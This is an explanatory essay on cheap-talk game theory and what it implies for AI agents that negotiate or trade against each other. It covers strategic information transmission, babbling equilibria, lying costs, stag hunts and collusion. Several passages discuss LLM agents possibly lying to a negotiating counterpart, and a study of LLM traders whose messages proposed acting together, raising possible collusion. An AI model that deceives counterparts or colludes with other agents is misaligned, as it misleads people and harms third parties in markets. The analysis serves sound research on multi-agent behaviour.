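# When costless messages between competing AI agents should and should not change outcomes

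## What a costless message is and how to tell whether it mattered

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody, and contain claims the listener cannot check. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly among people, firms and governments. It now matters for software too, because companies have begun to let AI programs bargain for them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes programs that negotiate supplier contracts, and Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a study in which five leading AI models bargained with one another.

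In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) imagines two AI agents haggling over a second-hand bicycle. Suppose the seller's agent asks for $80 and the buyer's agent answers, "I cannot go above $50." The buyer's limit may be $50, but it could also be $90, because a buyer willing to pay $90 would also want the seller to believe the limit is $50. The seller cannot read the buyer's instructions, and if the buyer's agent pays $65 a minute later, it faces no penalty for its earlier claim.

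Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described such communication as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable", and the buyer's sentence is all three. Typing it takes the same effort whether it is true or false, the buyer remains free to pay more, and the seller cannot verify it. "Cheap" refers only to the direct effect of the words on anyone's payoff. If the seller drops the price on hearing them, they have affected payoffs indirectly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use this point to answer economists who ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk is free. Listeners act on what they hear, and a speaker who misleads a listener may suffer from the listener's mistake.

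If any one of these properties changes, a different theory applies. A worker who completes a difficult degree sends a costly signal if a less able worker would find the degree too much effort. A seller who uploads a dated repair invoice offers checkable evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* groups models of such evidence as those in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A buyer makes a binding offer by submitting a $50 bid that the platform will enforce once the seller accepts. Bargaining software often combines binding offers with free text. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for instance, the contract is numerical and the accompanying text is not binding, so the researchers could delete the text and keep the offers.

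### A game with one speaker and one listener

Whether the seller should listen depends on what both sides stand to gain. A game consists of the players, the moves open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. The Rayco Corporation doesn't know and thinks the two are equally likely, but it has to give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally is the sender, who knows something and speaks, and Rayco is the receiver, who hears the message and acts. Each cell below lists Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

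| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Nothing that Sally says appears in the table, which is what makes her words cheap.

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the most, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best replies to one another, so no player gains by changing only their own. In one equilibrium, Sally states her ability truthfully and Rayco gives her the matching job. If she lied, a high-ability Sally would get 0 instead of 2, and a low-ability Sally would get 0 instead of 1. Rayco cannot do better than believe her. On average, Sally earns 1.5 and Rayco earns 2.

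The same game has another equilibrium. Suppose Rayco ignores what Sally says. It then does best to give her the undemanding job every time, for an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 0.5 from the demanding job. Since her words change nothing, Sally has no reason to make them depend on her ability, and if they don't, Rayco is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Sally's average falls to 0.5 and Rayco's to 1.5, so both do worse than with honest talk, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

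Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd in this game. Sally has no reason to lie, so Rayco could ignore her message only by treating plain English as gibberish. They hold that when people share a language, cheap talk can fail because the listener doesn't believe the speaker, but not because the listener doesn't understand.

Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it instead of 0. Sally then wants that job whatever her ability, so she will always claim high ability. Rayco learns nothing from the claim because both kinds of Sally make it. If Rayco believed her anyway, it would average 0.5 instead of the 1.5 it could get by ignoring her.

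The buyer's message about $50 looks much like this altered game. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result in a model of conflict where every type of sender prefers the same response, so costless messages cannot distinguish the types and only babbling remains. The buyer's case differs in that a buyer who would pay $90 but says $50 may drive away a seller who needs $60, and the fear of losing the deal gives keen buyers some reason to sound keen. When interests conflict only in part, messages can carry rough information but not exact figures.

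### Why AI agents might talk differently

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, chooses messages and actions on behalf of someone, called the agent's principal. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) calls natural language the native action space of these models, so cheap talk is an obvious theory to apply to them.

However, the theory usually assumes a sender that tells the truth only when doing so raises its payoff, whereas developers train language models to give users helpful and truthful answers. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a tension between this "helpful assistant" disposition and the role of a competitive player, and argues that the tension makes the models especially sensitive to their prompts and to other agents' behaviour. An LLM agent might therefore tell the truth more often than its payoffs justify, and a line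 or two of instructions might be enough to undo this tendency.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, considers Claude negotiating for one person against an AI agent that negotiates for another. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. It should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", but it may decline to reveal things. By this standard, an agent whose principal would pay $90 should not say "I cannot go above $50". It may say that it would like to pay $50, or keep its limit to itself.

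If every buyer's agent kept to that rule, and sellers knew it, the sentence would work much like checkable evidence. Buyers with a limit of $50 would announce it, and a seller could guess that a silent buyer had more to spend. But the sentence is still cheap talk to the seller, whose agent may not know which model it faces or what that model's principal has told it to do. A document about intended conduct is also weak evidence of actual conduct, and the norms are not settled. Loupia reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

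### Measuring information, influence and gain

Suppose an experimenter records thousands of such exchanges. To find out whether the messages mattered, the experimenter has to answer three questions, each of which needs its own measurement.

- **Does the message vary with the facts, or with what the sender later does?** If so, it is informative: a receiver who knows how the sender talks can predict better with it than without it. The facts may be a price limit, and the later action may be a move that the sender announced beforehand, as players can in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.
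- **Does the receiver's action vary with the message?** If the receiver would have done the same under any other message, the receiver ignored it.
- **Who gains?** A message is manipulative if the sender means it to mislead the receiver for the sender's own gain. The manipulation succeeds if the receiver acts on the message and loses.

It is tempting to think that informative messages must be having an effect, since otherwise why would anyone send them? Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found a case where they had almost none. They trained pairs of small neural networks by trial and error on games with random payoffs, letting each network send a free message before it moved. To see whether an agent's message m predicted its next action a, they computed the mutual information between the two:

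SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

This score is zero when the message gives no clue to the action. It was about 0.20 in games with two actions per player and above 0.5 in larger ones, so anyone reading the logs would have concluded that the agents were announcing their moves. The researchers then held each game fixed, changed the message, and measured how much the other agent's choice probabilities changed. They barely changed in 89% of the two-action games and nearly all of the eight-action games.

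The researchers also trained agents whose messages they scrambled before delivery, so that nobody could learn from them. In the two-action games, the senders' original messages still predicted the senders' actions about as well as without scrambling (0.198 against 0.202). This happened because a single network produced both the message and the move. When the researchers used separate networks, the score fell to 0.03. The messages were also largely redundant, because both players could see the payoffs and work out the likely move from them. Calling a message informative therefore means little unless it adds to what the receiver already knows.

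Switching the channel off is not enough to measure a message's influence. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so an agent may play worse without messages even if the messages contained nothing useful. With language models, any text in the prompt may also shift behaviour. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) looked for this effect by replaying recorded two-action games to small language models while changing only the latest message. They measured how likely the model was to switch actions from one round to the next.

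In the model Falcon 3 7B, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 4.4 percentage points compared with no message, but unrelated dummy text lowered it by 4.8. Testing the real message only against no message would have credited the partner's words with an effect that dummy text produced just as well. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points, more than the 7.4 points for dummy text.

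The choice of filler also matters. When Lorè and colleagues presented the dummy text as if the partner had sent it, Falcon's reduction disappeared and Qwen switched more than it did with no message. Compared with that placebo, the partner's actual words did affect Falcon, although nonsense from a partner may itself unsettle play. Comparing messages with filler is still much better than comparing them only with silence.

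Payoffs show who gained only relative to a baseline. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes lying, deception and damage. A lie is a statement that the sender believes is false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Deception leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Damage leaves the receiver with a worse decision than another available message would have. A sender can therefore lie to a receiver who ignores every message, but cannot deceive or damage that receiver. Another possible baseline is what the receiver would have done on its prior beliefs alone. Relative to that baseline, Rayco loses 1 on average if it believes the boastful Sally in the altered game.

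Intention is harder to establish, because a transcript does not show it directly. An experimenter can at least check whether agents make false statements more often when doing so benefits them.

None of these measurements tests whether a message is literally true. Suppose buyers' agents always understate their limits by $20. A buyer who would pay $70 says "I cannot go above $50", and one who would pay $90 says "I cannot go above $70". Every statement is false, but a seller who knows the habit can work out every limit exactly. Sobel calls this kind of anticipated exaggeration puffery, which is lying that deceives nobody. The habit might not last, because once sellers add $20 back, buyers have a reason to take off $40. Now suppose every buyer claims a limit of $50, whatever the real limit is. A buyer whose limit really is $50 is telling the truth, but a sensible seller gives the statement no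 weight. Counting lies would misjudge both cases, because the false statements were useful to the seller and the true one was not.

### Two meanings of "should"

Asking what the seller should make of the buyer's sentence can mean predicting what players would do if each replied as well as possible to the others. In that sense, the seller should ignore a claim that every buyer would make. But Farrell and Rabin stress that an equilibrium is a set of strategies meeting certain technical conditions and need not be a plausible forecast. Babbling is always an equilibrium, so the theory by itself often allows both talk that works and talk that fails.

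"Should" can also mean "would be good", which requires saying for whom. The agents' principals might well prefer more honesty than equilibrium permits. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the standard model of a biased adviser, the adviser (the sender) never reveals everything in equilibrium. Yet Sobel notes that, under a condition from that paper, both sides would expect, before the sender learns the facts, to do better if the receiver were fully informed. The freedom to lie hurts the sender too, because the receiver discounts what it hears. This doesn't justify one-sided candour in a price negotiation, where a buyer's agent that volunteers its $90 limit to a seller that reveals nothing will probably cost its principal money.

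Talk can also suit both principals and harm everyone else. Suppose one firm says to its rival, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm would like the rival to believe this whether or not it plans to cut anything, so in theory the offer is suspect. Antitrust law still discourages such talk, and Farrell and Rabin judge that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gave two competing LLM traders in simulated markets a message channel and had another model label samples of their messages. Of the labelled messages, 71% proposed or referred to acting together, but the label records only what a message mentions, not whether the traders colluded. A quarter of the messages proposed trading less, mostly along the lines of "V is zero. Let's stay neutral", where V is the asset's value. Declining to trade when there is no news is innocent.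 Another 44% proposed trading more, whereas colluding traders would normally hold back. To learn whether the messages cost anyone else in the market money, one would have to compare orders and profits with and without them.

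## Theory of messages about private information

A buyer who says "I cannot go above $50" has some reason to lie and some reason to tell the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such a speaker in a simple case where one side knows a number and gives advice, the other side acts on the advice, and both know how far apart their wishes are.

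Suppose a supplier knows how many crates of apples a shop will sell next week. The shop doesn't know this and has to decide how many to order. The supplier wants the shop to order a little more than it can sell, but not a lot more, because the supplier has to take back unsold crates. Before the shop orders, the supplier sends it a free message about demand.

Write demand as t, a share of the 100 crates that the shop has room for, so that t = 0.40 means 40 crates. The shop considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it orders a, the losses are:

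- shop: (a − t)²
- supplier: (a − t − b)²

The shop does best by ordering exactly t, while the supplier wants it to order t + b. Both sides know b, the supplier's bias. Each loss is the square of the miss, so doubling the miss quadruples the loss.

### Why the supplier cannot reveal everything

Let b be 0.12, and suppose the supplier always reports demand exactly and the shop believes it. A supplier who sees a demand of 0.40 could get the order it wants by reporting 0.52, so honesty is not its best reply. As with the buyers who understated their limits by $20, correcting for a known habit of exaggeration only encourages more of it. The same problem arises with any code that reveals demand exactly, because a supplier who sees 0.40 can send the message meant for 0.52.

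In equilibrium, the orders that follow different messages must differ by at least 2b. The supplier is indifferent between a low order and a high order when its ideal order is halfway between them, which happens at a demand of (low + high)/2 − b. It prefers the low order when demand is below that level and the high order when demand is above it. The shop's best reply to each message is to order the average demand among the cases in which the supplier sends it. The low order therefore cannot exceed the demand at which the supplier is indifferent, which means that high − low ≥ 2b. This minimum spacing limits how many different orders can fit between 0 and 1.

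The supplier therefore reveals only which of a few intervals demand lies in. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria in their model always take this form. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

Call the boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. A shop that knows only the interval orders its midpoint. At a boundary tᵢ the supplier must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If it strictly preferred the upper one, it would also prefer it at slightly lower demand, where it is supposed to send the lower one. Its ideal order at the boundary is therefore halfway between the two midpoints:

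tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The extra length keeps the supplier from exaggerating, because the higher message covers so many higher demands that the resulting order would exceed even what the supplier wants.

If the first interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). This must equal 1, so

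ℓ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] / N

An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if ℓ is positive, which requires 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

N(b) = −1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 + 2/b), rounded up.

Every smaller number of intervals, down to one, is also possible. *Truthful AI Advisors* tests language models against these predictions using four biases, for which the formula gives the following results.

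| Bias b | Most intervals | Boundaries | Length of top interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.263 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.653 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Even a supplier who wants the shop to order just one extra crate can't credibly tell it whether demand is 75 crates or 99. The supplier can be much more precise when demand is low, because a supplier who wants large orders has little to gain from understating demand.

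Once b reaches 1/4, no informative equilibrium is left. With two intervals, the midpoints are always 0.5 apart, so the point halfway between them is 0.25 above the lower midpoint. The boundary between the intervals is also above the lower midpoint, so a bias of 0.25 or more puts the supplier's ideal order at the boundary past the halfway point. Wherever the boundary is, a supplier at or just below it would therefore exaggerate by choosing the higher message.

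### The case of b = 0.12

With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. The first has length (1 − 4 × 0.12)/2 = 0.26. The shop orders 0.13 when it hears that demand is low and 0.63 when it hears that demand is high. When demand is 0.26, the supplier's ideal order is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both orders.

At any other level of demand, the supplier strictly prefers one message. When demand is 0.20, it wants an order of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it sends the low message. When demand is 0.30, it wants an order of 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it sends the high message.

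The theory determines what the shop learns from the supplier's message, but not how the message is worded. The supplier could say "demand is below 26 crates", or it could name a random number between 0 and 26 each time. In the second case, the transcript would contain figures that look exact, but the shop would learn only that demand was below 26 crates.

The average losses in this example are as follows.

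| | Shop | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier reveals everything and the shop believes it | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Two messages | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

In each row the supplier loses b² = 0.0144 more than the shop, because the shop always orders the average demand consistent with what it has heard, so its errors cancel out over time. The average order is 0.5 in all three rows, and the supplier cannot raise it. The shop's suspicion makes orders less accurate, which increases both sides' losses by the same amount.

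The shop could also let the supplier choose the order. The supplier would always order 0.12 too much, so the shop would lose 0.0144, less than half of what it loses when it chooses the order itself after hearing the supplier's message. Dessein (2002), whose result Kartik recounts in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, showed that in this model the decision-maker does better by delegating than by relying on talk whenever talk could be informative.

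### Choosing among the equilibria

Babbling is still an equilibrium here, with the shop ordering 50 crates whatever it hears. Should an observer expect that outcome or the one with two messages?

Both sides do better on average in the informative equilibrium, but that isn't enough reason to expect it, because the supplier speaks after learning the demand and may by then prefer babbling. A supplier who sees a demand of 38 crates wants an order of 50, which is what it gets under babbling, while the informative equilibrium leads to an order of 63. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) points out that whenever there are several equilibria, for some value of the private information the sender gets its favourite action from babbling. It also explains that the usual tests for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help, because they restrict how a listener may interpret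 messages that nobody was expected to send, and when messages are costless one can always suppose that every message is already in use.

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, assumed instead that players share a language, so that even an unexpected claim has a clear meaning. Suppose the shop is in a babbling equilibrium, where it ignores messages and orders 50 crates, and the supplier says, "Demand is below 17.3 crates." If the shop believed this, it would order the midpoint, about 8.7 crates. When demand is exactly 17.3, the supplier wants an order of 29.3, which is equally far from 8.7 and 50. It prefers 8.7 if demand is lower and 50 if demand is higher. Only a truthful supplier would make the claim, so the shop should believe it, and the babbling equilibrium does not survive.

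The two-message equilibrium also fails Farrell's test. The supplier could announce, "Demand is above 59.3 crates." A shop that believed this would order 79.7 instead of 63, and the supplier would prefer that exactly when the claim was true. But if shops accepted the new claim, the old "high" message would cover only demands between 26 and 59.3, and shops would respond to it by ordering about 43. Suppliers with demand somewhat below 59.3 would then start making the new claim too, and it would stop being true. Chen and colleagues note that when this model has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes the test. The test has some predictive value in other games. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018), people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it passed.

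Chen and colleagues proposed a less demanding test, which they called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium fails if the sender whose private information has the lowest possible value would do better by proving that value. Suppose a supplier facing zero demand wants the shop to order 12 crates. If the supplier could prove that demand was zero, the shop would order nothing, which is 12 crates from the supplier's ideal. Under babbling the shop orders 50, which is 38 away, so babbling fails. In the two-message equilibrium the shop orders 13, which is only 1 away, so that equilibrium passes.

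In this model, the test always leaves only the equilibrium with the most intervals. A supplier with zero demand wants to prove that its demand is zero only if the first interval is longer than 4b. Whenever the first interval is that long, the formula for ℓ implies that an equilibrium with one more interval exists.

The test depends on what the supplier would do with proof that it doesn't have. Chen and colleagues justify this by arguing that real communication is rarely pure cheap talk. They gave the sender a small chance of being honest and the receiver a small chance of being credulous, or added a small penalty for lying, and then let these chances or penalties shrink towards zero. The equilibria that remained in the limit passed the test. The result requires monotone strategies, meaning roughly that higher demand never leads to a lower claim.

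Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* by modelling how players learn. If strategies are monotone and the players keep switching to best replies, they converge on a single equilibrium. This gives some reason to expect informative talk between players who have adjusted to each other over many rounds, but weaker reason to expect it in a first exchange between strangers.

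### When lies cost something or some listeners believe them

So far, a false forecast has not in itself reduced the supplier's payoff. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, such as k(m − t)², where m is the forecast. The penalty could represent a possible fine, the work of doctoring figures, or a dislike of lying, which an LLM agent might acquire in training.

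At each level of demand, the supplier weighs the benefit of nudging the shop's belief upward against the cost of a slightly bigger lie. Where the forecast m reveals demand, these balance when

dm/dt = b / [k(m − t)]

If forecasts rise one for one with demand, the left side is 1 and the exaggeration m − t equals b/k. With b = 0.12 and k = 1, a supplier with a demand of 40 crates forecasts about 52. The shop expects this exaggeration, subtracts 12 and orders 40. Exaggerating lowers the supplier's payoff without misleading the shop, but the supplier can't profitably stop, because the shop would take an honest forecast of 40 to mean a demand of about 28.

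Suppliers have little room to exaggerate near the top of the scale, so in this example any supplier facing demand of 83 crates or more claims 100, and the shop orders about 92. Below 83, the shop learns demand exactly, whereas free talk could tell it only whether demand was above or below 26. More suppliers make the highest claims as the cost of lying falls, and forecasts approach the truth as that cost becomes very large. Lying costs can also make talk informative when the bias is too large for free talk to work. With k = 1, forecasts carry some information for any bias below 1.25. Kartik notes that this fits laboratory evidence that people reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts.

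Credulous listeners can have much the same effect as lying costs. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, considered a sender who addresses a whole population and cares about its average response. Suppose the supplier publishes one forecast for many shops with the same demand. A share α of them take it literally, and the rest work out what it means. In equilibrium, the supplier forecasts

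m = t + b/α

If a quarter of the shops are credulous and the bias is again 12 crates, the supplier adds 48 crates to every forecast. When demand is 40, it forecasts 88. The credulous shops order 88, while the others subtract 48 and order 40. The average order is 52, which is what the supplier wants, so it has no reason to exaggerate more or less. With the same forecast, the supplier informs three quarters of the shops and manipulates the rest. This difference would not show up in an experiment that recorded only the average order.

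The fewer credulous shops there are, the more the supplier has to exaggerate to move the average. If only one in ten were credulous, it would add 120 crates. The formula therefore holds only if forecasts have no upper limit. If they could not exceed 100 crates, the supplier would run out of higher forecasts to send, as it does with lying costs.

Kartik and colleagues also studied a single listener who might be credulous. In this case, the sender exaggerates so much that a credulous listener would go further than the sender wants. The sender stops at the point where exaggerating more would lose as much if the listener is credulous as it would gain if the listener is savvy. This happens even when the listener is savvy, as long as the sender thinks it might be credulous.

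### Consulting more than one adviser

The shop might try to keep the supplier honest by asking someone else. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) let a decision maker consult two experts in turn. Consulting both never helped when they were biased in the same direction. A second supplier who also wants large orders has little reason to correct the first one's exaggeration. Consulting both always helped when the experts were biased in opposite directions. For example, if the shop's landlord wants fewer crates in the storeroom, the landlord will contradict a supplier who overstates demand, and the supplier has to take that into account when it speaks. One round of advice still cannot reveal everything, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

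The advantage of opposite biases depends on what the decision maker can do with the advice. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* studies delegation to experts and finds that a second expert can help even if it is at least as biased as the first, and that the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found a way to get full revelation when a decision has several parts. Suppose the shop sells apples and pears, and two suppliers know the demand for both. The first wants the shop to order too many apples but agrees with it about pears, while the second wants it to order too many pears but agrees with it about apples. The shop can ask the first supplier about pears and the second about apples, and neither has a reason to lie.

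This method works only if the suppliers don't collude. If each exaggerated slightly on the other's behalf, both would gain and the shop would lose. A shop that uses the method therefore has to worry about whether its suppliers can talk to each other privately.

### Reputation and longer conversations

A supplier that will never deal with the shop again has no reason to protect its reputation. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a speaker who advises the same listener repeatedly. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend who shares its interests or an enemy with opposed ones, but it learns after each round whether the message was true. An enemy who lies gains once, but reveals itself and loses its influence. It may therefore tell the truth while the stakes are small and wait to lie until the gain outweighs the loss of trust.

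How much the shop's trust should grow after a true forecast depends on how likely an enemy would have been to lie. Suppose the shop gives the supplier a 50% chance of being a friend, and thinks there is a 50% chance that an enemy would have lied this week. A true forecast raises the chance of a friend to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 67%. But if even an enemy would have told the truth this week, the chance stays at 50%. A long record of honesty about small orders is therefore weak evidence of honesty about a very large one. Reputation also depends on lasting identity, since a supplier that can come back under a new name has little to lose by lying.

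More talk can matter even within a single decision. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that when both sides can speak over many rounds, they can reach outcomes that a single message cannot produce, even if only one of them has private information. The shop has no facts to offer, but it can contribute randomness. The supplier and the shop each pick "heads" or "tails" at random and announce it at the same moment. If the words match, they play one equilibrium, and if not, another. As long as one side picks each word with equal probability, the other cannot change the odds of a match.

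Such a lottery can help because what the supplier is willing to reveal early on depends on what it expects to happen next. It might refuse to reveal something if it knew which equilibrium would follow, but reveal it if each were equally likely. However, both sides must announce their words at the same time. In a chat where they take turns, whoever speaks second can choose whether the words match.

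## Theory of messages about intentions and in bargaining

A supplier's forecast does not change demand, but someone who says "I will go to the opera" still controls whether they go, and being believed may change what they want to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to a stated intention.

- **Self-committing:** if the listener believes the announcement, does the speaker want to carry it out?
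- **Self-signalling:** does the speaker want the listener to believe the announcement only if it is true?

In the simplest example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together. Meeting at any of three good restaurants is worth 3 to each of them, a poor diner by the railway station is worth 1, and neither enjoys eating alone. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to say this, because it would send him to the wrong place. Her announcement therefore passes both tests, and Roberto should believe it. Without talk, they might both go to the diner because the station is the obvious place to meet, and each get 1 instead of 3.

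### The battle of the sexes

Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight. Pat's payoff comes first.

| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat: opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat: fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If Pat says "I'm going to the opera" and Chris believes it, Chris will go to the opera too. Pat then gets 2 by going to the opera and 0 by going to the fight, so the message is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because if Pat were really going to the fight, Pat would want Chris to go there too. If only Pat can speak, they meet at the opera.

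When both can speak, Pat may name the opera and Chris the fight. Each announcement would be credible alone, but together they don't settle where the two will go. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

Talk still helps. Without it, the game has an equilibrium in which each player goes to their own favourite event with probability 2/3. They meet 44% of the time and average 0.67 each, less than the 1 that either would get by giving in to the other. With talk, both players first name an event at the same moment. If they name the same one, they go there. Otherwise, they randomize as before. In the symmetric equilibrium of this longer game, each names their own favourite 80% of the time, and they meet 62% of the time and average 0.93 each.

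A second round of talk raises the average to 0.996. Further rounds bring it closer to 1 but never above it, so the chance of meeting never exceeds two thirds. Farrell studied payoffs of this kind for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that talk cannot coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly. A coin toss that both agreed to respect would give Pat and Chris 1.5 each on average.

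### The stag hunt

Farrell and Rabin take their next game from Aumann (1990). Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two people, and hunting rabbits, which takes one. In each pair of payoffs, Artemis's comes first.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has one equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt rabbits. The stag equilibrium is better for both, but hunting stag is riskier. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, she expects a payoff of 9p from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits. She should hunt stag only if p is above 7/8.

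Suppose Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." The announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signalling, because Artemis wants Calliope to believe it whether or not it is true. Even if Artemis secretly means to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and only 7 when Calliope hunts rabbits too. Aumann concluded that the announcement gives Calliope no information, and that even an agreement to hunt stag would not be self-enforcing.

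The objection depends on the difference between 8 and 7. If a lone rabbit hunter got 6 instead of 8, Artemis would want the other hunter to hunt rabbits whenever she did, and her announcement would pass both tests.

Farrell argued in 1988 that it matters whether the speaker chooses an action before or after speaking. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, Aumann's suspicion is reasonable. If she has not yet chosen and expects Calliope to believe her, she will want to do what she said. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* tested Aumann's conjecture on people, with only one player sending messages. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in getting the two hunters to coordinate on the stag.

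This reply assumes that Artemis expects Calliope to believe her. If Artemis puts the chance of Calliope hunting stag below 7/8, she will play safe, but she still loses nothing by saying "stag" first. Talk can therefore work here if both players expect it to, and fail otherwise.

A mild dislike of lying would also answer Aumann's objection. A rabbit hunter gains only 1 by misleading Calliope, so she would not lie if her dislike of lying outweighed that gain. If an LLM agent had such a dislike, the other agent would still need to know about it, because Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that her partner will too.

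### Promises in the prisoner's dilemma

Susan and Roberto now work on a joint project, and each chooses high or low effort. Susan's payoff comes first.

| | Roberto: high | Roberto: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan and Roberto each get 1 more from low effort than from high effort, whatever the other does. Her promise of high effort is not self-committing, because she would rather break it even if he believed it. It isn't self-signalling either, because even if she plans low effort, she wants him to work hard, which gives her 8 instead of 6. Even if Roberto fully trusted her, he would choose low effort. If they play once and care only about these payoffs, he should ignore the promise.

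Farrell and Rabin note that experimental subjects often behave as if they wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. If exploiting Roberto made Susan feel bad enough to lower her payoff by more than 1, she would want to match his high effort. The game would then become a coordination game, in which a promise could help.

### Repetition and collusion

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile without any such feelings. Suppose Susan and Roberto start a new project every week, and each values next week's payoff at δ times this week's, either because they are impatient or because the partnership might end. Susan proposes that both work hard until someone shirks, after which neither ever works hard again. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. If Susan shirks she gains 1 this week and loses 1 in every later week, so she keeps to the plan if

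1 ≤ δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. The plan is then an equilibrium.

Low effort every week is also an equilibrium, as are many patterns in between. Talk can help the players settle on one of these equilibria. They then keep to it because they could lose future cooperation, not because they promised. If both knew which week was the last, they would shirk in that week. They would then have nothing to lose by shirking the week before, and so on back to the first week.

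Talk can also weaken the punishment for shirking. After Susan has shirked, she and Roberto would both gain by agreeing to forget it and start again. But if Roberto always accepts her apology, she loses very little by shirking.

Price collusion works the same way. Take two firms with no production costs, selling at a price of $12 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If they split the monopoly output, each produces 3 units, the price is $6 and each earns $18. A firm that cheats does best by producing 4.5 units, and earns $20.25 that period. If its rival responds by competing and produces 4 units from then on, cheating doesn't pay as long as δ is at least 0.53.

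Section 1's offer, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", is thus self-committing if the firms are patient enough. But Aumann's objection applies again, because a firm that means to cheat also wants its rival to accept. It would then earn $20.25 for one period, instead of the $16 it earns without an agreement.

Farrell and Rabin point out that a harsher punishment can remove this problem by leaving the cheat worse off than if it had never made the offer. Suppose the rival would respond to cheating by producing 8 units for one period. The cheat could then earn at most $4, which is $12 below its ordinary profit, and for any δ above 0.36 this loss outweighs the $4.25 it gained. The offer would then be self-signalling. The threat has to be believable, though, and the rival would be tempted to produce fewer than 8 units. If the cheat produces 2 units, the rival earns $16 by producing 8 but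 $25 by producing 5.

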